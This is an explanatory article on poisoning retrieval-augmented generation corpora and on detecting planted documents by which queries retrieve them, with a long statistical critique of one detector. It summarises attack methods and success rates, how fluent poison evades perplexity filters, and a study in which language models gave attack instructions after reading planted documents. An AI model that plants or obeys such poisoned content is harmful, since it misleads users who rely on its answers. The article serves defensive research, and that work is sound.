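# Detecting poisoned or sensitive documents in retrieval corpora by which queries retrieve them

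## Retrieval-augmented systems and poisoned documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents relevant to the user's question, and a language model then writes its answer from them. The collection of documents, called the corpus, may hold public text such as Wikipedia pages and forum posts, or private text such as a hospital's patient records. Companies use RAG because it lets a model draw on material that is newer than its training data or was never public. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the corpus some influence over the answers, and a document planted for that purpose is called a poisoned document. One family of detectors looks for poisoned documents by running many queries against the corpus and recording which documents each query retrieves.

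### From query to answer

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into eight steps. After the user sends a query, a retrieval phase picks out the relevant documents and a generation phase turns them into an answer. Before any queries arrive, the operator cuts the files into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In OpenAI's hosted search service, a passage by default has up to 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and overlaps the next by 400, according to the company's guide, *Retrieval*. In the research literature, "document" usually means a passage of this kind rather than a whole file.

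The system also embeds each query, and the retriever compares the result with the stored embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The retriever keeps the k documents with the highest scores, the top-k, and the system places them next to the query in the model's prompt. Documents outside the top-k have no effect on that answer. OpenAI's service returns at most ten documents by default, and *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives three to five as common practice.

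Embedding search handles paraphrase well but is weaker on exact strings. Keyword search works better for product codes, specialist jargon, dates and people's names, according to Microsoft's *Hybrid search using vectors and full text in Azure AI Search*. The standard keyword formula is BM25, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s. It adds up a weight for each query word that a document contains. Words that are rare in the corpus weigh more, each repeat of a word adds less than the last, and matches in long documents count for less.

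Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges the results. For each query, Thornton rescales each set of scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, α × (embedding score) + (1 − α) × (BM25 score). Microsoft's service uses reciprocal rank fusion, which considers only a document's rank in each list. It adds up 1/(c + rank) across the lists, with c often set at 60, and sorts the documents by their totals.

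An example in OpenAI's guide shows the difference, using three sentences scored against a query about when we went to the moon. The two similarity columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two columns apply the two merging rules to them. OpenAI's keyword measure is simple word overlap, which is cruder than BM25.

| Candidate sentence | Embedding similarity | Keyword overlap | Weighted average, α = 0.5 | Rank fusion, c = 60 |
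|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 | 65% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.03227 |
| Names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon | 43% | 27% | 0.54 | 0.03226 |
| Praises a moon cake | 28% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03227 |

Embedding search alone finds the right sentence, although it shares no word with the query. The weighted average ranks the Armstrong sentence first, and rank fusion ties the moon cake sentence with the lunar landing sentence. This corpus has only three sentences, and real result lists are seldom in exactly opposite orders, but in real systems too, whether a document reaches the top-k depends on the retriever's settings as well as on the document. A detector that scores documents by when they are retrieved therefore has to use the same retriever as the live system.

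### Poisoned documents and their aims

No part of the system checks whether a document is true. Retrievers rank documents by relevance alone (*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026), and language models have trouble telling a false statement in the prompt from real knowledge. Getting a false statement into the corpus is often easy. An attacker can edit a Wikipedia page, post on a forum or put up a website that the operator's crawler will visit, and an insider can upload a file.

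The attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first posted in February 2024) set the pattern for later research. For the attack to work, a poisoned text must reach the top-k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer once the text is in the prompt (the generation condition). In the paper's running example, the system names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. With five planted texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 clean ones, and without access to the retriever, the attack produced the false answer on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries. On a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the figure was 95%. Corpus size evidently offers little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few documents that closely match the same question.

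However, poisoning works best on questions for which the corpus holds few sound documents. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran 13 published attacks, including PoisonedRAG. In their setup, the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets. Its success rate fell to 11% when they added further texts with the correct answer to the corpus, and to 3% when they added even more.

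Researchers often sort these attacks by the output the attacker wants, such as a false answer or a refusal to answer. For a detector that watches retrieval, the range of queries that bring the document up is more informative. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, measured three such ranges with one attack method on nine embedding models and a corpus of 8.8 million passages:

- One known question. A single planted passage took first place for every one of 50 test queries, on all nine models.
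- A whole topic, such as a public figure. Ten passages, roughly one in a million, reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on the topic, averaged over eight topics, on six of the nine models.
- Nearly every query. A hundred passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of general queries on most models.

These are worst-case figures, since the attacker in this study has a full copy of the embedding model, but they still give a fair idea of the relative difficulty of each aim. The broadest aim is the hardest, although *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages (2023)* had already shown that planted passages could be retrieved for queries their makers had never seen. A document that achieves this aim is a hub, which means it is retrieved for an unusually large share of unrelated queries.

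Each aim leaves a different pattern in retrieval records. Poison for one question may surface for that question and almost nothing else, topic poison surfaces across a cluster of related queries, and a hub surfaces everywhere. The term "universal" can mislead. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, use it for poisoning of medical question-answering systems in which the documents come up for any user who sends the attacker's chosen queries, rather than for all queries.

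### What a few targeted documents do to retrieval

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of the harm. The study used two public test collections, SciFact (5,183 documents, 300 queries) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents, 323 queries). For each query, the researchers added five documents written around that query, equal to 0.10% of SciFact or 0.14% of NFCorpus. They measured retrieval quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when documents that human judges marked as relevant rank near the top of the first ten results. With hybrid retrieval, the score fell from 0.465 to 0.183 on SciFact (a 61% drop) and from 0.267 to 0.160 on NFCorpus (a 40% drop).

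The hybrid in this test paired BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older way of making embeddings, but a modern embedding model did no better under attack. Its score on SciFact dropped from 0.713 to 0.269. The attacker needed only one document, not all five, to enter the top ten for every SciFact query and pull the hybrid's score down to 0.328.

The planted documents were retrieved because they resembled the query. When Sung and colleagues appended malicious instructions to the planted text, BM25's results on SciFact did not change, and the modern embedding model's barely changed. Partial knowledge of the query was often enough. On 162 longer SciFact queries, knowing two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the usable ones, put planted documents into the top ten 39.5% of the time, and knowing four did so 89.5% of the time.

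The study measured only retrieval, so it gives no rate of false answers. On SciFact, 54.7% of the attacked queries still retrieved at least one relevant document, compared with 66.3% before the attack, and a model that reads relevant and poisoned documents together might still answer correctly. The test also assumes the attacker has a separate set of documents for each query, which takes a lot of effort. The results are good evidence that targeted poisoned documents can be retrieved, but weaker evidence of how often users would be misled.

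Hybrid retrieval offers some defence. Thornton planted pairs of documents tuned to embedding search in a corpus of 67,941 posts from a security forum. Both documents in a pair reached the top five in 38% of 50 attacks under pure embedding search and in none under hybrid search. Attacks tuned to both channels reached the top-k in all 25 trials, but only 20% to 44% of them, depending on the weight α, also stayed out of the results for most ordinary queries. Thornton ran these 25 trials on a sample of 2,000 documents, where a planted text competes with far fewer documents, so the results are not strictly comparable with those from the full corpus. Still, hybrid retrieval is not a reliable defence against an attacker who knows it is in use.

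### Sensitive documents

A sensitive document is a legitimate one whose retrieval by the wrong person, or for the wrong purpose, would do harm. Arzanipour and colleagues give patient records and confidential audit reports as examples. The attacker in this case only sends queries and adds nothing to the corpus. A RAG system might reproduce a record word for word in its answer, or it might reveal that the record exists. In an attack known as membership inference, someone could work out whether a named patient's file is in the corpus by asking a medical assistant the right questions.

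A poisoned document corrupts the system's answers, so an operator who finds one deletes it. A sensitive document is true and somebody needs it, so the operator instead limits who can retrieve it to keep its contents confidential. Because both kinds may be retrieved mainly by queries on delicate subjects, they can look alike in retrieval records, and the operator cannot tell from a flag alone whether to delete a document or restrict access to it.

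### Reading documents or watching retrieval

Poisoned documents can evade inspection of their text, which is the most obvious way to look for them. A common test is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and is high for gibberish. Early attack text was often gibberish, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a perplexity filter caught their own basic attack. When they altered the attack to produce more fluent text, it kept most of its success with the filter in place. Zou and colleagues used a language model to write the misleading part of their texts in ordinary prose, and any perplexity threshold that caught most of their poison also flagged a large share of the clean corpus. Removing exact duplicates didn't help either, because each planted text was worded differently. Zhang and colleagues tested a wider set of attacks and found that detection-based defences made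 a negligible difference to most of them.

Language models now write fluent text at very little cost, so a document's wording is poor evidence against a competent attacker. Retrieval patterns are harder to disguise, because a poisoned document is useless unless it is retrieved for the target queries, however it is worded, and a defender can observe that. The query pattern differential, a score Thornton proposes, compares how often a document is retrieved for sensitive queries and for ordinary ones. It can reveal a poisoned document only if the defender runs queries close enough to the attacker's targets.

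Rules based on how documents match queries can also remove legitimate documents. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any document that covered nearly all of a query's weighted vocabulary. On SciFact, the rule removed every planted document that repeated a full query, with little loss in retrieval quality. It also removed them on NFCorpus, but there it halved the retriever's score with no attack under way, from 0.267 to 0.134. Half of NFCorpus queries have at most two usable words, and a relevant document will often contain all of them.

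### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 10 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 28 documents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 20 | 9,970 | 9,990 |
| Total | 28 | 9,972 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned (8 of 28, or 29%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean documents that the detector flags (20 of 9,990, or 0.2%). F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.42.

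Most of the flags in the table are false alarms, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.2%, because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by almost a thousand to one. In a corpus of a million documents with the same 10 poisoned ones, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms and 8 true finds, a precision of 0.4%.

All these figures are for one threshold, the score above which the detector flags a document. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but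 it includes thresholds that are unusable in practice. At a false-positive rate of 20%, reviewers of even this small corpus would have to read some 2,000 clean documents.

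## Scoring a document by the queries that retrieve it

The query pattern differential (QPD) gives each document a score between 0 and 1 according to which queries bring it up. The defender needs two query sets: sensitive queries, on subjects that an attacker is likely to target, and benign queries, which stand for ordinary use. A document's retrieval frequency on a set, written f, is the share of the set's queries for which the document appears in the top-k. The score is

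QPD(d) = f_sensitive(d) / (f_sensitive(d) + f_benign(d))

A document that comes up only for benign queries scores 0, one that comes up equally often for both sets scores 0.5, and one that comes up only for sensitive queries scores 1. Thornton first published the score in December 2025, as one of five detection methods in a study mainly about hybrid retrieval. In the March 2026 revision, Thornton calls a score near 1 "the signature of a targeted poisoning attack".

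The score can also be read as a probability. If we choose one of the two sets by coin toss, draw a query from it at random, and the retriever returns document d, then QPD(d) is the probability that the query was sensitive. The score therefore measures how lopsided a document's retrievals are, regardless of how many there are. If no benign query retrieves either of two documents, a document retrieved by every sensitive query and one retrieved by a single sensitive query both score 1.

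### Running a scan

Thornton (2025), in *Corpus-Dependent RAG Poisoning*, the code repository that accompanies the study, gives an example with 100 benign and 20 sensitive queries. A scan of that kind has five steps:

1. Collect the two query sets. In the repository's example, the benign queries come from the system's own logs and the sensitive ones describe attacks typical of the field.
2. Run every query through the live retriever, with its usual embedding model, hybrid weight and k, and record which documents come back.
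3. For each document that comes back at least once, count the sensitive queries and the benign queries that returned it.
4. Divide each count by the size of its query set to get the two retrieval frequencies.
5. Compute QPD, and flag every document above the chosen threshold for a person to read.

The scan takes only 120 searches. It doesn't use the language model, and nobody has to judge which documents are relevant to which query. A document's rank within the top-k doesn't affect its score, so a first-place result counts the same as a tenth-place one.

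Each score also depends on the rest of the corpus, because documents compete for k places. An attacker who plants 15 documents for one question can fill all ten places in a top-10 search, and the scan will miss the other five until the operator deletes some of the ten and scans again. Scanning with a larger k than the live system uses could retrieve all 15. *Studying Retrievability of Publications and Datasets in an Integrated Retrieval System* (2022) likewise notes that a larger cutoff raises the scores of more documents on a related measure. But some of the added documents would never reach the language model, so their hits don't affect the system's answers.

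### What the score assumes

QPD works if poisoned documents are retrieved for the attacker's target queries but not for other queries, and if clean documents don't show the same pattern. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven.

A poisoned document can do harm only if its target queries retrieve it, but the defender has to guess what those queries are. The guess need not be exact when the attacker targets a whole topic, since unseen queries also retrieved the passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif wrote for a topic. It has to be much closer when the poison is written for one question.

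Dormancy is a less secure assumption. It is based on attackers wanting their planted documents to escape notice, which is harder if the documents often appear in ordinary results. Thornton counts an attack as stealthy if its documents are retrieved for fewer than 30% of benign queries, but concedes that real systems would probably set the limit below 5%. A document retrieved for every sensitive query has a QPD of 0.77 if it is also retrieved for 30% of benign queries, and 0.95 if it is retrieved for 5%.

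Many of Thornton's own planted documents were not dormant. In a corpus of 96,561 Wikipedia articles, they were retrieved for 50% to 70% of benign queries. If the benign set used for QPD gave the same rates, even a document retrieved for every sensitive query could score no more than 0.59 to 0.67. In a later run of 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the mean benign rates were 92% to 100%, which would cap the score at about 0.5, the same as for a hub. These rates may overstate the problem, since the sample was small and each scenario had only five benign queries. Still, Thornton plausibly explains them by noting that few Wikipedia articles use the vocabulary of computer security, so a planted text full of it is the best match for any query with a security-related word. Whether a poisoned document stays dormant therefore depends partly on the rest of the corpus, which the attacker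 may not control.

Thornton planted documents in pairs, and only the "trigger" in each pair, which carries the harmful content, clearly fits the pattern. The "sleeper" is mostly about legitimate subjects, and Thornton's formula for tuning it rewards closeness to a benign query and penalises closeness to the malicious one. A sleeper successfully tuned this way would have a low QPD. The formula may contain an error, because it seems inconsistent with the study's criterion for success, which requires the malicious query to retrieve both documents. If the formula is correct, the score would probably catch only the trigger.

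The assumption about clean documents is the weakest. Thornton argues that QPD is robust across corpora because it measures a document's behaviour rather than static properties such as rare words. But once the retriever and queries are fixed, the texts in the corpus completely determine which documents are retrieved. Queries about resetting passwords retrieve a genuine page on that subject because it matches their words, or at least their meaning. The score therefore still depends on vocabulary, and a corpus devoted to a sensitive subject will contain many clean documents with high scores.

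### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers in information retrieval were counting the queries that return a document long before RAG existed. In 2008, Azzopardi and Vinay, in *Retrievability*, argued that users see a collection only through the system that searches it, and that evaluators should therefore measure how easy each document is to reach. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) gives their measure as

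r(d) = Σ o_q · f(k_dq, c)

The sum runs over all queries q in the set. The weight o_q reflects the importance of the query, k_dq is the rank of document d for that query, and c is a cutoff. In the simplest version, f is 1 if the document ranks within the cutoff and 0 otherwise, so r(d) is a weighted count of the queries that return the document. If each of n queries has weight 1/n and the cutoff is k, r(d) equals the retrieval frequency. QPD is one retrievability score divided by the sum of two such scores.

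Researchers first measured retrievability to look for bias in ranking systems, such as when a search engine makes some documents nearly impossible to find, and most retrievability studies still do this. They usually sort the documents by score and plot the running total, which gives a Lorenz curve. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, then summarizes the curve as one number. It is 0 when all documents are equally easy to retrieve and approaches 1 when a few documents account for nearly all retrievals.

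Some documents can be retrieved far more often than others even in a clean corpus, so an unusually high or low retrieval rate alone does not make a document suspicious. QPD partly accounts for this because overall popularity cancels out of the fraction. If one document is retrieved twice as often as another on both query sets, the two have the same score.

The older work used far more queries. According to *Retrievability in an Integrated Retrieval System* (2023), Azzopardi and Vinay used about two million, generated automatically from single words and word pairs that were common in the collection. The paper also reports an objection from patent search, where missing a document can have serious consequences, that a single retrievability figure is hard to interpret. A QPD score is hard to interpret too, because a poisoned page and a specialist manual can get the same score for different reasons.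 Wilkie and Azzopardi added topics to the measurement in *A Topical Approach to Retrievability Bias Estimation*, which is a step towards comparing query sets on different subjects.

Search engines had to deal with planted pages well before RAG systems did. Web spammers built pages to rank for chosen queries, often ones that brought in advertising money, so the queries that led to a page were evidence of whether it was spam. *Query-log mining for detecting spam* (Castillo, Corsi and colleagues, 2008) looked for that evidence in users' search logs. Some spam detectors of the period also used the same form of fraction, scoring an unknown site as s/(s + h), where s and h were the numbers of known spam and known honest sites among the sites most similar to it in the web's link structure.

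The advantage of a log is that it records what users actually asked. But a document planted for a rare question won't appear in the log until somebody asks that question, and by then the false answer may have reached a user. A QPD scan can find the document earlier, provided the defender thinks of the question before a user asks it.

In the RAG literature, the closest description of a predecessor comes from Arzanipour and colleagues. They credit Tan and colleagues with a filter that runs a sample of queries, records which ones retrieve each document, and removes documents with "narrow support", meaning those retrieved almost exclusively by a small set of trigger queries. But the work they cite, *Glue Pizza and Eat Rocks* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), describes an attack that plants content in a RAG system without knowing what users will ask. The attribution therefore looks like a mistake,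 and Arzanipour and colleagues give no test results for the filter either, so it is best treated as an untested proposal.

Narrow support alone is a poor test because nearly every clean document has it. In a corpus of 67,941 documents, the size of the security forum in Thornton's study, a top-10 search returns the average document for about one query in 6,800. QPD adds the condition that the few queries that retrieve a document should be ones the defender has marked as sensitive, which leaves far fewer candidates.

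### Four documents and 120 queries

In an invented example of how the score behaves, an operator runs 20 sensitive and 100 benign queries, the set sizes in Thornton's repository, and retrieves the top 10 documents for each. The results include a poisoned page (A), a genuine guide to recovering a locked account (B), a general overview of account security (C) and an obscure page that hardly any query retrieves (D).

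| Document | Sensitive hits (of 20) | Benign hits (of 100) | QPD from raw counts | QPD from rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, poisoned page | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, genuine recovery guide | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, overview | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| D, obscure page | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two QPD columns differ because the query sets differ in size. C scores 4/(4 + 8) = 0.33 from raw counts, which suggests that it mostly serves ordinary users. It scores 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08) = 0.71 from rates, because it comes up for 20% of sensitive queries and only 8% of benign ones. Rates are better because raw counts make any document look more benign as the operator adds benign queries. Thornton's formula does not specify whether "freq" is a count or a rate.

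Scores computed from rates and from raw counts rank the documents identically and give the same AUROC, because both rise with the ratio of sensitive to benign hits. The same threshold, however, has a different meaning for each. With these set sizes, a document that comes up equally often on both sets scores 0.5 from rates but only 0.17 from raw counts. The repository's example uses a threshold of 0.2. If the code uses raw counts, a document with one sensitive hit exceeds that threshold unless it also has at least four benign hits. If it uses rates, the document needs at least 20 benign hits to stay at or below the threshold. An operator who copies a threshold from another system has to know which version produced it and, for raw counts, how large the query sets were.

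D is a more serious problem because it ties with A at the maximum score on the basis of only one hit. If the 20 queries were a random sample of possible sensitive queries, the 95% confidence interval for D's true retrieval frequency would be about 1% to 24%. Its lack of benign hits is compatible with a true frequency of up to almost 4% for benign queries. D's true score could therefore be close to 1 or well below 0.5.

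A scan can produce many documents like D. The top-10 results for the 20 sensitive queries have 200 places, and any document that fills one of them but is retrieved by no benign query scores exactly 1. In the extreme case, 200 documents would share the top score after one hit each. Changing the threshold would not help, because any threshold below 1 flags all of them and a threshold of 1 flags nothing.

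The operator also cannot safely ignore them, because poison written for a single question can have the same record as D if the sensitive set contains that question only once.

A and B have the same two counts, so no formula based only on those counts can separate them, whether it is QPD, a repaired version of it or a machine-learning classifier. Recording which queries returned each document might help, but not if the same six queries returned both, which is likely when an attacker imitates a genuine recovery guide. To tell A from B, a reviewer needs other information, such as who uploaded each document and whether its instructions are correct. Documents like B will be common wherever the corpus covers a sensitive subject well.

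### Documents that no query returns

If none of the queries returns a document, both of its frequencies are 0 and its QPD is 0/0, which is undefined. At top-10, 120 queries can return at most 1,200 different documents, so in a corpus of 67,941, at least 98% of the documents get no score. Returning every document at top-10 would take at least 6,795 queries.

Thornton does not give a rule for this case. Returning 0, a common way to avoid division by zero, would put untested documents in the same class as documents retrieved only by benign queries. It is safer to report untested documents separately as unscored. Counting them as true negatives would also cap the false-positive rate in this example at 1.8%, even if the detector flagged every document it scored.

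An unscored document may still be poisoned, because the scan only checks whether it reaches the top-k for those 120 queries. Using more queries or a larger k would reduce the number of unscored documents. At top-50, the same queries could return up to 6,000 documents.

### Repairs for small counts

Statisticians have standard remedies for scores based on only a few events. Those below are general tools applied to the example, not tested parts of QPD.

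Smoothing adds a small constant, ε, to both frequencies before the division:

smoothed QPD = (f_sensitive + ε) / (f_sensitive + f_benign + 2ε)

The constant pulls every score towards 0.5, most strongly for documents with few hits. With ε = 0.05, equal to one sensitive hit in this example, A scores 0.88 and D drops to 0.67, about level with C. The constant also prevents division by zero by giving a document with no hits a score of 0.5, but the operator should still list that document as unscored.

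Adding the same constant, ε, to both rates avoids a problem with the common shortcut of adding half a hit to each count before dividing by the size of the set. Half a hit is 2.5% of 20 queries but only 0.5% of 100, so with the shortcut, a document that no query had returned would score 0.83 and rank above C. The value of ε is a judgment, and an operator would need examples of known poison to fit it properly.

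More simply, the operator could require a minimum number of sensitive hits, say three, before flagging a document. This would exclude D and similar documents, but it would also miss poison aimed at a single question unless the sensitive set includes several wordings of that question.

Fisher's exact test replaces the score with the probability that a document's hits would be at least this concentrated on the sensitive queries if they had fallen on the 120 queries at random. For A, the first hit has a 20/120 chance of falling on a sensitive query, the second then has a 19/119 chance, and so on down to 15/115 for the sixth. The product is about 1 in 94,000. D's single hit has a 1 in 6 chance of falling on a sensitive query. For C, the chance that at least four of its 12 hits would fall on sensitive queries is about 1 in 9.

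| Document | QPD from rates | Smoothed QPD (ε = 0.05) | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, poisoned page | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 in 94,000 |
| B, genuine recovery guide | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 in 94,000 |
| C, overview | 0.71 | 0.66 | 1 in 9 |
| D, obscure page | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 in 6 |
| Never returned | none | 0.50 | no evidence |

The test scores A and D far apart, although QPD treats them as equal. It also ranks D below C, because C's mixed record is slightly less likely to arise by chance than D's single hit.

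A scan tests many documents at once, and with enough of them some will look unusual by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each probability by the number of documents tested. If the 120 queries returned 1,200 different documents, A's corrected figure would be 1,200/94,000, or about 0.013, which is below the conventional limit of 0.05. A document with five sensitive hits and no benign ones would have a corrected figure of about 0.10, which is above the limit. So with these query sets, a document needs at least six sensitive hits to stand out, even if it has no benign hits.

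The multiplier should count only documents that at least one query returned. The test takes each document's total number of hits as given, so a document with no hits cannot produce a false alarm. Multiplying by all 67,941 documents in the corpus would give A a corrected figure of about 0.7, and the operator would dismiss A.

Bonferroni's correction is strict because it aims to prevent even one false alarm in the whole scan. An operator with reviewers to check the flags may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are due to chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this rate by sorting the documents from lowest to highest probability and applying a looser limit further down the list.

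B passes these tests exactly as A does. A low probability is evidence of a real link between a document and the sensitive queries, and a genuine recovery guide has such a link because it is about account recovery.

### Related queries are not independent evidence

All the probabilities above treat the 120 queries as independent trials, but in practice they are not. A defender usually writes several versions of the same question, and a document retrieved for one wording is likely to be retrieved for the others. Six hits on six wordings of one question are therefore much weaker evidence than six hits on six unrelated questions.

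The effect can be large. Suppose the 20 sensitive queries are four questions in five wordings each, and the 100 benign queries are 20 questions in five wordings each. A's six hits must then come from at least two questions. If they come from exactly two, we should count two hits among the four sensitive questions and none among the 20 benign ones. The probability that both hits fall on sensitive questions by chance is 4/24 × 3/23, or 1 in 46, compared with the earlier figure of 1 in 94,000.

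An operator can allow for this by counting each question once, however many of its wordings return the document. Another option is a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "sensitive" and "benign" among whole questions and checks how often chance produces a score as high as the observed one. Neither method can make up for a lack of variety in the queries. There are 10,626 ways to label four of 24 questions as sensitive, so the smallest probability the permutation test can give is 1 in 10,626. After Bonferroni's correction for 1,200 documents, that becomes 0.11, so even a document that came up for every sensitive query and no benign one could not pass. Extra wordings make the scan more likely to find a poisoned document, but only additional questions strengthen the statistical evidence.

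## How well the score found poisoned documents in tests

The only published test of QPD appears to be Thornton's own. QPD beat three other detectors on both corpora. On the harder one, a security forum, it found only one in six planted documents at the false-positive rate Thornton proposes for live use. Several of the published figures are inconsistent with each other, so these results are uncertain.

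### The experiments

The tests used two corpora: 67,941 posts from the Security Stack Exchange forum and 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Thornton embedded and searched both in the same way, so the retriever should not account for differences in their results.

The attacks covered three scenarios, in which a user asks how to bypass a company's login system, how to extract data from databases, or how to override a language model's instructions. Each scenario had one target query, five benign queries and a pair of planted documents, the sleeper and the trigger. An automated search then altered up to 15% of the tokens in each document to adjust its embedding, while a perplexity limit kept the text fluent. Each corpus received nine attacks, three trials of each scenario.

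An attack counted as successful if both documents reached the top 10 for the target query (co-retrieval) and fewer than 30% of benign queries retrieved them (stealth). The test used only five benign queries, which is too few to measure stealth well. Each query counts for 20%, so the test cannot distinguish a document that surfaces for 5% of ordinary queries from one that never does.

| Corpus and scenario | Co-retrieval | Stealth | Both |
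|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, login bypass | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Stack Exchange, data extraction | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Stack Exchange, instruction override | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Wikipedia, all scenarios | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

On the forum, most attacks met only one of the two conditions. On Wikipedia, every target query retrieved its pair, but so did too many benign queries, even after the articles were re-embedded.

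Two further experiments measured harm rather than detection. In the first, Thornton put planted documents directly into the prompts of five language models, alongside five harmless documents. Across 15 scenarios, the share of answers containing usable attack instructions ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4. The sleeper alone never produced such an answer, so the trigger is the most important document to detect.

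The second experiment used 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Thornton reports no detection results for this corpus. Planted documents written for other corpora failed in all three scenarios, while documents tuned to the vendor's system ranked first or second in all three. Thornton takes this as evidence that attacks depend on the corpus, but the vendor's system also used a different embedding model, which could explain part of the failure.

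### Detection results

Thornton compared QPD with three other ways of scoring a document:

- Keyword rarity averages the inverse document frequency of the document's words, which is high for words that few documents in the corpus contain.
- Distance from the corpus centre is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the document's embedding and the average embedding of the corpus.
- Co-retrieval clustering looks for documents that appear together in search results unusually often.

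The table gives the best F1 score for each of four methods. A fifth method, which looks for sudden rises in how often a document is retrieved, was not tested because it needs records from a live system.

| Detector | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 | 3.7 |
| Keyword rarity | 0.400 | 0.010 | 40 |
| Distance from corpus centre | 0.182 | 0.014 | 13 |
| Co-retrieval clustering | 0.182 | 0.003 | 62 |

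QPD scored highest on both corpora, and its score dropped the least from one to the other. Its score of 0.171 on the forum was still poor, and the other three methods were close to useless there.

In the same study, QPD's recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01% was 66.7% on Wikipedia and 16.7% on Stack Exchange. These figures are more useful to an operator than the best F1 scores because they show the share of poisoned documents the detector finds at a tolerable number of false alarms. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use.

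### Checking the figures

The F1 scores are probably upper limits. Thornton's December 2025 abstract describes them as obtained "under optimistic thresholding". The March 2026 paper drops that phrase but still labels them "best F1 scores" in its table. Thornton probably tried many thresholds on documents already known to be poisoned or clean and reported the best result. An operator who doesn't know which documents are poisoned can't choose a threshold this way.

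The paper does not state how many poisoned documents the detectors were looking for, but the other figures narrow it down. F1 also equals twice the number of finds divided by the sum of planted and flagged documents. Nine pairs make 18 planted documents, and on Wikipedia a recall of 66.7% would mean 12 finds. With eight false alarms, F1 is 24/(18 + 20), or 0.632, exactly as published, and the false-positive rate is 0.008%, which rounds to 0.01%. (Nine planted documents, with six finds and four false alarms, would also give 0.632.)

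The same count of 18 planted documents is inconsistent with the Stack Exchange results. A recall of 16.7% would mean three finds among the 18, and a false-positive rate of 0.01% is about seven false alarms. F1 would then be 6/(18 + 10), or 0.21, which is higher than the supposed best of 0.171. A count of 12 also gives an F1 above 0.171. Six planted documents would fit, because one find and seven false alarms give an F1 of 0.14, and another threshold could then give the best score of 0.171.

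So either the two corpora contained different numbers of poisoned documents or at least one published figure is wrong. A different number would matter because F1 rises with the share of poisoned documents even when the detector is no better. A detector that finds three of six planted documents and raises 26 false alarms has an F1 of 0.171. With 18 planted documents and the same recall and false-positive rate, it would find nine, still raise 26 false alarms, and have an F1 of 0.34. QPD's advantage on Wikipedia would then shrink from a factor of 3.7 to 1.9.

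These counts are also too small for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 84% for 12 finds out of 18, and about 3% to 56% for one out of six. The real uncertainty is greater because the trials repeated only three scenarios. A detector that found everything in two scenarios and nothing in the third would have a recall of two-thirds.

Thornton converts the false-positive rates into "alerts per day", giving 9.7 for QPD on Wikipedia and 6.8 on Stack Exchange. Both figures are 0.01% of the number of documents in the corpus, so they are false alarms per full scan. They would be daily figures only if the operator rescanned the whole corpus every day, and even then most of the alerts would be repeats. Thornton also describes the rate as one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, which is a different quantity. At that rate, a service that answers 100,000 queries a day with ten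 documents each would make a million retrievals and raise 100 false alarms a day.

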